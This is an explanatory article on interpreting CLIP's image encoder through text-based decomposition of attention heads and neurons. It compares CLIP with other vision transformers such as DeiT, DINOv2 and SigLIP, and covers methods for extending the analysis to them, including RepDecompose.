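# Applying CLIP interpretation methods to other vision models and comparing the features they find

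## What is special about CLIP, and which models is it compared with?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. They are trained together so that the vector of an image is close to the vector of its caption. Researchers can therefore compare the output of part of the image network with the vectors of a few thousand sentences to get a description of it in plain words. This has made CLIP a popular subject of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

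Most other vision models have no text network, so labeling their parts with text as in CLIP requires additional tools. They were also trained on different data, either images with class labels or images alone. Researchers therefore have to test separately how far the findings about CLIP hold for vision models in general, which requires a way to apply the methods to other models and a way to compare the features they find.

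### The vision transformer

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of $P \times P$ pixels give $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The network also uses a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch. It starts out the same for every image and is updated with information from the patches as it passes through the network. Its final state is often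 used to summarize the whole image.

These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. The MLP layer processes each token separately. It expands the vector to a larger number of units (3,072 in ViT-Base), applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and maps the result back to the original length. In a transformer, "neurons" usually refers to these units. ViT-Base has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and ViT-Large has 24 blocks with 16 heads each. ViT-L/14 means ViT-Large with 14-pixel patches.

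No layer overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them, so that the vectors form a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Write $Z^l$ for all the token vectors after block $l$, MSA for attention and MLP for the MLP layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps (layer normalisation), one block computes

$$\hat{Z}^l = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^l = \hat{Z}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l).$$

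Unrolling this over all $L$ blocks gives the final class token as a plain sum:

$$[Z^L]_{cls} = [Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} [\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} [\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{cls}.$$

In ViT-Base, the sum has 25 terms: the starting value and the outputs of 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. Much of the work on CLIP relies on this sum because it lets researchers examine what a single component contributed to the output. But the sum alone does not show how the terms depend on one another. For example, what the tenth block adds depends on everything the first nine added.

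### CLIP's training and the shared space

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, built up from the common words of English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first tried two ways of training a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. Training it only to match captions with images was about four times as efficient as the better of the two.

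Training runs in batches. From $N$ image-text pairs the two encoders produce $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors, and the training procedure scores all $N \times N$ combinations. The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, it is

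$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert_2 \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert_2},$$

where $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders, $I$ is an image and $t$ a text. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For image $I_i$ with caption $t_i$ the loss is

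$$-\log \frac{e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j)}},$$

with $\tau$ a learned scale. This is a multiple-choice question with $N$ answers. A mirror-image term asks which of the $N$ images belongs to a given caption, and the full loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion combinations, of which 32,768 were right.

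CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, which lets it classify images without training on the classes. To classify an image, one encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for every class and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. The shared space also gives interpretability researchers labels without extra work. In CLIP's ViT versions, a linear map projects the final class token into this space. Because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped terms, the output of a single attention head can be mapped into the same space as the sentences. The text-based decomposition that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt introduced is based on this property.

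The training loss favors matching image-text pairs that score higher than mismatched ones, but the matching score need not be near 1. In practice, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, a "modality gap" that *BiCLIP* (2026) describes for both CLIP and its successor SigLIP. The sentence nearest to a component's output is therefore only the closest of the candidates, and may still describe the component badly.

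Much research on "CLIP" uses OpenCLIP, an open replication. Gandelsman and colleagues studied three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs. These models share CLIP's method, and their training data also depends on CLIP. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), the builders of LAION-2B filtered it with OpenAI's own CLIP. Agreement between CLIP and OpenCLIP is therefore weaker evidence of a general truth about vision models than agreement between CLIP and a model without these connections.

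### Models trained on class labels

An "ordinary" or "vanilla" ViT is trained to name the class of an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 classes), its superset ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) and JFT, a Google collection of 303 million images. When trained on ImageNet alone, their Large models did worse than their Base models, so the design seemed to need a lot of data. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the architecture of ViT-Base but changes the training. *MultiNet with Transformers* (2023) reports that DeiT reaches 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet with no outside data. One variant of DeiT has a second summary vector beside the class token, called the distillation token, which it uses to learn to reproduce a teacher network's output. A convolutional teacher,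 from the older family of networks that slide small filters over the image, worked better than a transformer of similar accuracy.

Two other label-trained models, Swin and MaxViT, differ in architecture from the plain ViT, in which every token can exchange information with every other. *Swin Transformer* (2021) restricts attention to small windows, which shift from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. Swin also merges neighbouring regions step by step, so the grid of vectors shrinks with depth, as the overview *Vision Transformer* (2022) explains. MaxViT repeats a unit that combines convolution with two kinds of attention, one within local blocks and one over a sparse grid that spans the image, according to *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023). Its weights also commonly come from ImageNet; *A novel method to enhance pneumonia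 detection* (2024), for instance, starts from such a model. The sum of equally long vectors given above does not hold as written for either design.

### Models trained on images alone

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO on ImageNet without labels. DINO uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives large and small crops of an image, and the teacher receives only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of unnamed dimensions. Training changes the student's weights to bring its distribution on one crop closer to the teacher's on another, by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, where $p_t$ comes from the teacher and $p_s$ from the student. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's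 output prevents the two networks from settling on the same output for every image. DINO keeps the name "class token", although its training uses no class labels.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, added a second, patch-level task in which the student receives an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output for them. They trained on 142 million images without captions, arguing that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so a model trained on text may miss fine detail. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the method up to 6.7 billion parameters and a core set of 1,689 million images, selected from about 17 billion on Instagram. In long training runs, the patch tokens became less local and more similar to the class token. To fix this, they used Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities among an image's patches close to those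 from an earlier stage of training.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained with an image-only loss, but human categories can still influence them through the choice of training images. Oquab and colleagues selected DINOv2's images from a pool of 1.2 billion by visual similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet, and a tenth of DINOv3's training batches consist only of ImageNet images. A dog-breed feature in DINOv2 may therefore partly reflect the many dog breeds in ImageNet.

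Masked models are trained only to predict hidden parts of the image. Masked autoencoders reconstruct the missing pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes I-JEPA, which predicts the vectors that a second, slowly updated encoder assigns to the missing regions. These are typically four blocks that each cover 15 to 20% of the image. The rationale is that vectors can leave out unimportant pixel detail.

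### Models trained on captions with another loss

SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders and replaces the multiple-choice question with a series of yes-or-no questions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, score every combination of image $i$ and text $j$ on its own:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j) + b)\big),$$

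where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned offset that allows for the great excess of false pairs. The new loss did better in batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew. SigLIP also learned from a different collection, Google's WebLI, so a difference between SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP need not come from the loss.

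*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also learns to write captions and locate what they describe. The last fifth of its training adds self-distillation and masked prediction, similar to DINO's. It is an image-text model with some image-only training, so it doesn't represent either group well. It summarizes the image with a separate attention-pooling step at the end, where a plain ViT would use the class token.

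| Model | Objective | Training data | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | name the class | ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT | no |
| DeiT | name the class, in one variant also match a teacher | ImageNet | no |
| Swin | name the class | ImageNet, ImageNet-21k | no |
| MaxViT | name the class | commonly ImageNet | no |
| DINO | match a teacher across crops | ImageNet without labels | no |
| DINOv2 | as DINO, plus hidden patches | 142 million selected web images | added later |
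| DINOv3 | as DINOv2, plus Gram anchoring | 1,689 million selected Instagram images and other sets | added later |
| I-JEPA | predict vectors of hidden regions | ImageNet without labels | no |
| CLIP | pick the matching caption in the batch | 400 million image-text pairs | yes |
| SigLIP | judge each image-text pair separately | WebLI, English pairs | yes |
| SigLIP 2 | as SigLIP, plus captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction | WebLI, 10 billion images, texts in 109 languages | yes |

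"Added later" refers to a method called dino.txt. *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes it as training a text encoder to match a frozen image model, with a few small transformer layers added on top of the image model to help. This lets people query the image model with sentences, even though it was never trained on captions.

### Features and neurons

In this literature, a feature (many papers say "concept") is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to some property of images, such as stripes, a dog's ear or a beach in the background. Single neurons, of which ViT-Base has 36,864, are the obvious candidates, but they often make poor units because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent stripes, fur and water as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the first neuron has the value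 1 for stripes, it has the value −0.5 for both fur and water, so its value alone can't distinguish fur from water, although the three directions remain distinct.

*Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a post by the researcher Sonia Joseph, describes a "politics neuron" that Goh and colleagues reported in 2021. It represents either Donald Trump or LGBTQ themes, depending on how strongly it is active, so anyone who inspects only the images with the highest activation will miss one of the two meanings. Joseph doubts that superposition explains every such case. She also considers it unsettled whether the usual remedy, which is to extract features from a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder, gives better units of analysis than neurons.

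### The two founding questions

The comparison of CLIP with other models began as two suggestions for further work. Gandelsman and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by proposing to repeat the analysis on other CLIP architectures, such as ResNet, a convolutional network. They expected this to help explain how the output representations of different networks differ. Taken literally, the proposal covers only CLIP models, which vary in architecture but are all trained on captions.

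The other suggestion is to vary the training. Joseph's 2024 post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, lists comparing CLIP with a vanilla ViT as an open problem. Joseph called it an "unproven intuition" that CLIP is more interpretable. A caption such as "the tabby cat sat on the window" gives more detail than the ImageNet class "tabby cat", and more detailed labels may lead the model to represent different things separately. But in a first look at an ImageNet ViT, Joseph found attention heads specialised for corners and edges. This gives some reason for caution, since that model was not trained on captions.

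CLIP may seem easier to interpret than a ViT because its features are cleaner, or it might only be easier to describe because its text encoder supplies the descriptions. A test that scores each model by how well sentences fit its components would favour CLIP because of the text encoder, even if its features were no cleaner. OpenAI's CLIP also learned from 400 million images, while an ImageNet ViT learned from 1.3 million, so even a real difference in the features could come from the amount of data rather than the captions.

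## How does text-based decomposition explain CLIP's image encoder?

Gandelsman and colleagues started from the sum of layer outputs that forms the final class token. They applied CLIP's projection into the shared image-text space, a matrix $P$, to each term separately:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{cls}.$$

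The dot product of a term with a caption's vector is how much the term adds to the match between image and caption, before CLIP scales the vectors to equal length.

### From layers to heads and image positions

The output of an attention layer is itself a sum, over its heads and over the tokens they read from. For the class token it is

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

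Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is that token's vector. The learned matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ turns the vector into what the head writes to the residual stream. Token 0 is the class token and the other $N$ are patch tokens. Projecting one term gives

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

For a 224-pixel image, each of the 24 × 16 heads in ViT-L/14 reads from 257 tokens, so the attention part of the output consists of 98,688 such vectors. Adding them up over positions gives the contribution of one head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives the contribution of one image position:

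$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l,\,h} c_{i,l,h}.$$

Layer normalisation complicates this, because many versions of CLIP rescale the final class token $x$ before projecting it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} * x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This step is not linear, since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on all components at once. Gandelsman and colleagues ran the model on each image, recorded $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treated them as constants. They absorbed the factor in front of $x$ into $P$ and divided the constant in the brackets equally among the $c_{i,l,h}$. The terms still add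 up exactly to the output for that image, but the scale of each one depends on all the others. The normalisation at the input of each layer needs no such correction, because the decomposition uses only what the layers put out.

### Direct effects and mean-ablation

The vector $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$ is the head's direct effect, meaning what the head adds directly to the output. Components also have indirect effects, because later layers take their outputs as input. For example, if an MLP layer in block 10 marks a patch as fur and a head in block 22 copies this mark to the class token, the decomposition attributes the mark's effect on the output only to the head.

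Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find out which direct effects matter. They replaced a component's direct effect with its average over the ImageNet validation set and measured how far CLIP's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy without training on the classes) fell. This removes only what differs between images, because the average preserves whatever the component adds to every image alike. Later layers still receive the component's original output.

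| OpenCLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | With all MLP direct effects mean-ablated | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

Removing the direct effects of every MLP layer lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Accuracy also hardly changed when the ablation covered all attention layers except the last four, but it fell sharply when the ablation extended into those four. In ViT-L/14, this leaves the 64 heads in the last four layers to explain.

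Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, found an even stronger concentration. They ranked each head of an OpenCLIP ViT-L by how closely its output correlated with the full output, kept the top 5%, and set everything else to zero, including the MLPs. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% for a random 5% of heads.

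### TextSpan step by step

A head contributes a different vector for every image, so a label for the head has to describe how these vectors vary. Gandelsman and colleagues defined the variance that a set of descriptions $\mathcal{T}$ explains in a head's outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ on $K$ images as

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert_2^2,$$

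where $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the average output and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the descriptions' vectors can express. Trying every possible set would take far too long. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks one description at a time:

1. Collect the head's outputs on $K$ images.
2. Encode all candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
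3. Take the dot product of every candidate with every output, and choose the candidate whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Subtract from every output, and from every candidate, its part along the chosen direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has the desired size.

A two-dimensional example shows why step 4 is needed. Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) on four images. The outputs have an average of zero and a total variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The candidates are "a beach" at (1, 0), "a sunny beach" at (0.8, 0.6) and "a sunny sky" at (0, 1).

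| Description | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after subtraction | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a beach" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "a sunny beach" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a sunny sky" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

TextSpan first chooses "a beach", which explains 9 of the 10 units of variance. Subtracting that direction turns the outputs into (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and TextSpan then chooses "a sunny sky". Without the subtraction, "a sunny beach" would have come second with 6.12 units, although "a beach" already explains most of that variance. After the subtraction, "a sunny beach" and "a sunny sky" point the same way and would explain the remaining variance equally well. TextSpan chooses "a sunny sky" because its vector is longer, as the subtraction removed nothing from it.

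A TextSpan label names an axis along which the head separates images. In this example, the outputs lie at both 3 and −3 along "a beach", so the label does not mean that the head responds only to beaches.

Basile and colleagues showed that TextSpan is nearly identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm published in 2006. The main difference is that the older algorithm chooses candidates by the sum of absolute dot products instead of their variance.

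### The roles of the heads

Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general image descriptions as candidates. After a first look at the results, they asked for more descriptions of the kinds they had found, such as colors and letters, and ended up with 3,498 sentences. The added descriptions gave finer labels for the corresponding heads, but also made uniform lists more likely for colors and letters than for properties with only a few sentences in the pool.

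They then replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it may seem, because a head's output in ViT-L/14 can vary along only 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions cover nearly all of them. It is more informative that the sentence descriptions preserved more accuracy than either common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

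For some heads, the top descriptions all concerned one property. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled these heads by property, such as shapes, colors, textures, letters, animals, counting and geographic location. They also retrieved the images that scored highest on a head's top description, and the images generally matched it.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) later reached similar labels by analyzing the heads' weights instead of their outputs. It applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix $W_{VO}$ of each head in the same OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. This splits the matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, ordered by strength. It then describes each written direction with a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts, using an algorithm that balances close fit against coherence among the chosen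 entries. The table compares some of the results. Layers count from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | From outputs (TextSpan) | From weights (Gentile and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" | "two girls", "comedy duos" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | "surf culture", "southern california" |
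| Layer 22, head 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | "late december", "barren trees in winter" |
| Layer 23, head 11 | "A photo with the letter N", "A fin", "Unusual angle" | single letters such as "C", "M" and "S" |

This agreement makes it unlikely that the roles are artifacts of ImageNet or of the 3,498 sentences. Gentile and colleagues used images only to estimate the average image vector, which they subtracted to reduce the gap between image and text vectors. But both methods depend on CLIP's final projection and text encoder, so any error from either would affect both methods. Gentile and colleagues also found counterparts of some heads in other image-text models. The color head has counterparts in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and a location head has counterparts in ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP, a CLIP-type model with a different architecture.

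Many heads have no such clear role. For head 2 in layer 20, TextSpan returned descriptions including a police car, Laos and an alpine chalet. Gandelsman and colleagues considered three explanations: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a role only together. A mixed list can also come from the labeling method. TextSpan gave head 11 in layer 23 a mixed list, although the pool contained many letters and the head's strongest written directions were all letters.

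Some heads may combine several roles. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each must encode several. Basile and colleagues chose descriptions for only the first principal component of each head, the direction along which its outputs vary most, and compared them with TextSpan's descriptions of the whole head. The two lists were extremely similar for the letter head (layer 22, head 8) but differed substantially for others, which suggests that the roles of those heads are spread over several directions.

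Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tested whether heads with coherent labels matter more to the model. In six CLIP models, they took the top five TextSpan descriptions of each head, had ChatGPT name the common property, and counted the descriptions that three language models all judged to fit that name. They then disabled either the heads that scored 5 (consistent) or those that scored at most 1 (inconsistent). In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the consistent heads, but only to 65.4% without the inconsistent ones. Disabling the same number of random heads also reduced accuracy less than disabling the consistent ones. There were exceptions, such as the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, where disabling the inconsistent heads reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy more. The ViT-L/14 models generally lost less accuracy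 than the ViT-B/16 models, so single heads seem less critical at the model size where Gandelsman and colleagues labeled 64 heads.

The choice of descriptions also limits what TextSpan can find. Gentile and colleagues note that the original pool consists of scene-level sentences and leaves out unsafe content, so TextSpan could not have identified a head that responds to nudity or violence. When they gave TextSpan a larger pool, the ConceptNet entries, its labels still matched the images less well than labels for single written directions did. In November 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* still called the behavior of individual heads underexplored.

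### Locating objects in the image

Grouping the same vectors by image position shows which parts of the image contribute to its match with a text. For a text $t$, the score of position $i$ is $\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i}, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$, and the scores of all positions form a heatmap. It is not obvious that this should work, because by the last layers a patch token has collected information from the whole image, so its contribution may not be about its own patch.

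Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images in which annotators had outlined the object. They made a heatmap for the class name, subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, and marked every position above a threshold as part of the object. This classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, against 70.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The overlap between the marked and true regions, as a share of their combined area, rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. The late layers' contributions therefore retain enough information about position to separate an object from its background.

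Heatmaps for a single head are also a way to check its labels. In one example, head 13 in layer 22 matched a picture with "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the match came from the positions showing the Eiffel Tower.

### Removing background heads on Waterbirds

If a head's label is right, removing the head should have a predictable effect. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced to study models that rely on backgrounds. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto other scenes, and the task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. Water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests (*Just Train Twice*, 2021).

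In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on each background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary convolutional network trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% on average when the test images followed the training proportions, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

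CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background came from its own training data. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to represent geographic locations or types of place, and mean-ablated them. The table shows ViT-L/14's accuracy before and after.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1% → 92.1% | 66.2% → 77.8% |
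| Landbirds | 47.7% → 72.9% | 94.8% → 94.9% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points for landbirds on water and by 12 points for waterbirds on land, but hardly changed for the matching combinations, as expected if the removed heads represented the background and not the bird. Part of the gain may have another cause, because removing random heads also raised worst-group accuracy. In the best of five control trials, each removing ten random heads, it reached 57.7%. Choosing heads by their labels did about 15 points better than this control. The advantage was smaller in the other models, with 57.5% against 52.3% in ViT-B/16 and 43.3% against 37.0% in ViT-H/14.

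Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment on ViT-L/14, setting the heads' outputs to zero instead of to their average. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. Removing only the individual text-labeled directions related to backgrounds raised it to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. The original result therefore replicates fairly well, and part of what a background head does appears to be useful.

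Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, objected that summarizing the descriptions takes a lot of manual work and is often inconclusive. They replaced this step with an automatic comparison between two groups of images showing birds on mismatched backgrounds, those CLIP classified correctly and those it got wrong. For each group, they measured how much each head adds to the match between the image and the class names. They also found heads that represent the association between bird and background, which a label such as "location" would miss because it describes only the background.

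### Neurons and second-order effects

The small direct effect of the MLP layers does not make them unimportant, because attention heads can carry what they write to the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route for single neurons. When neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ at token $i$, it adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to that token, where $w^{l,n}$ is a fixed vector of output weights. The neuron's second-order effect is the part of this that later heads move to the class token:

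$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} \big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The first bracket depends on the image because it combines how active the neuron is at a position with how much a later head attends there. The second bracket depends only on the model's weights and is a vector in the shared space, so text can describe it.

An alternative is to replace the neuron's activation and measure the change in output, which captures its full indirect effect but can mask its contribution, because later layers often compensate for a missing component. This behavior is called self-repair. In layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, mean-ablating the neurons' activations left an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3%, while mean-ablating only their second-order effects left 29.6%, because the later layers could not compensate.

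The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before and among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A single direction per neuron, scaled differently for each image, reproduced the neuron's effect with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers could therefore describe a neuron by writing its direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors.

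Many of these descriptions combined unrelated things. One neuron's direction pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To test the descriptions, the researchers looked for words that neurons associated with the wrong class and used an image generator to add those things to pictures. When choosing between dog and deer, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such dog pictures as deer, compared with 6.3 for the best of the other methods they tried. For the other four pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified only 5 to 8 pictures in 100. The descriptions therefore identified real confusions, but mostly weak ones. The neurons also located objects slightly better than the heads' direct effects did, labelling 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% in the same comparison.

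The formula still leaves out two routes. A neuron can change where later heads attend, and it can change the activation of later neurons.

### What the method requires of a model

Measuring the direct effects of heads and the second-order effects of neurons requires the model's output to be a sum of its components' vectors. Labeling these vectors also requires a space shared with text. The output of an image-only model such as DINOv2 is such a sum, so researchers can compute and ablate each head's contribution, $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$, but they have no sentence vectors to compare it with.

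## How can the decomposition be carried to other vision models?

Text-based decomposition can be difficult to apply to other models if their output is not a simple sum, as in Swin, MaxViT and the convolutional versions of CLIP, or if they have no text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) proposes an algorithm for each problem. RepDecompose splits the output of many kinds of transformer into contributions, and CompAlign maps these contributions into CLIP's space, where text can describe them.

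### Splitting the output by working backwards

In a plain ViT, what a head adds to the class token stays there until the final normalisation. Swin has no class token and instead averages the vectors of all regions at the end. Each of its heads adds to the vector of every region, using only information from a small window. Between stages, Swin also merges patches by concatenating the vectors of four neighbouring regions and applying a normalisation and a linear map to produce one new vector. An early head's contribution therefore passes through up to three merges and an average before it reaches the output. Researchers could work out the resulting formula by hand, but they would need another one for MaxViT and for each new design after it.

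RepDecompose derives the split from the computation graph, a record of every operation in the model and its inputs. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. If an operation adds two inputs, as a residual connection does, the algorithm decomposes both and keeps all the terms.
2. If an operation is linear with one input, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, the algorithm decomposes the input and applies the operation to each term. It divides any added constant equally among the terms.
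3. If a linear operation combines several tokens or heads, the algorithm creates a separate term for each of them. Joining two heads' outputs end to end also counts as a sum, because $[a, b] = [a, 0] + [0, b]$.
4. If an operation is not linear, the algorithm stops and returns its result as a single term.

At every step, the terms add up to the value they came from. In a simplified example, a merge combines two regions that each hold one number. The first region holds 5, of which head A wrote 3 and head B wrote 2. The second holds 1, of which A wrote 4 and B wrote −3. The merge doubles the first number, subtracts the second and adds 4, which gives 13. With the added 4 split equally between the heads, A's share is 2 × 3 − 4 + 2 = 4 and B's is 2 × 2 + 3 + 2 = 9. A's share is smaller even though A wrote more than B in both regions, so adding up what each head wrote would have wrongly ranked A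 above B.

Layer normalisation is not linear, so Balasubramanian and colleagues treated its mean and standard deviation as constants, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done for CLIP. They also treated the attention weights as constants. They cut the graph at the input of every attention and MLP layer, which limits the result to direct effects. Without this cut, the algorithm would continue into earlier layers and return a term for every route from one component through another.

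Direct effects alone produce a very large number of terms if each token has a separate term. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore used one term for each head and MLP layer near the end of each model and combined everything earlier into a single term. This left 65 components for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 (five attention layers of 12 heads each, and five MLP layers), 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT. They did not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks.

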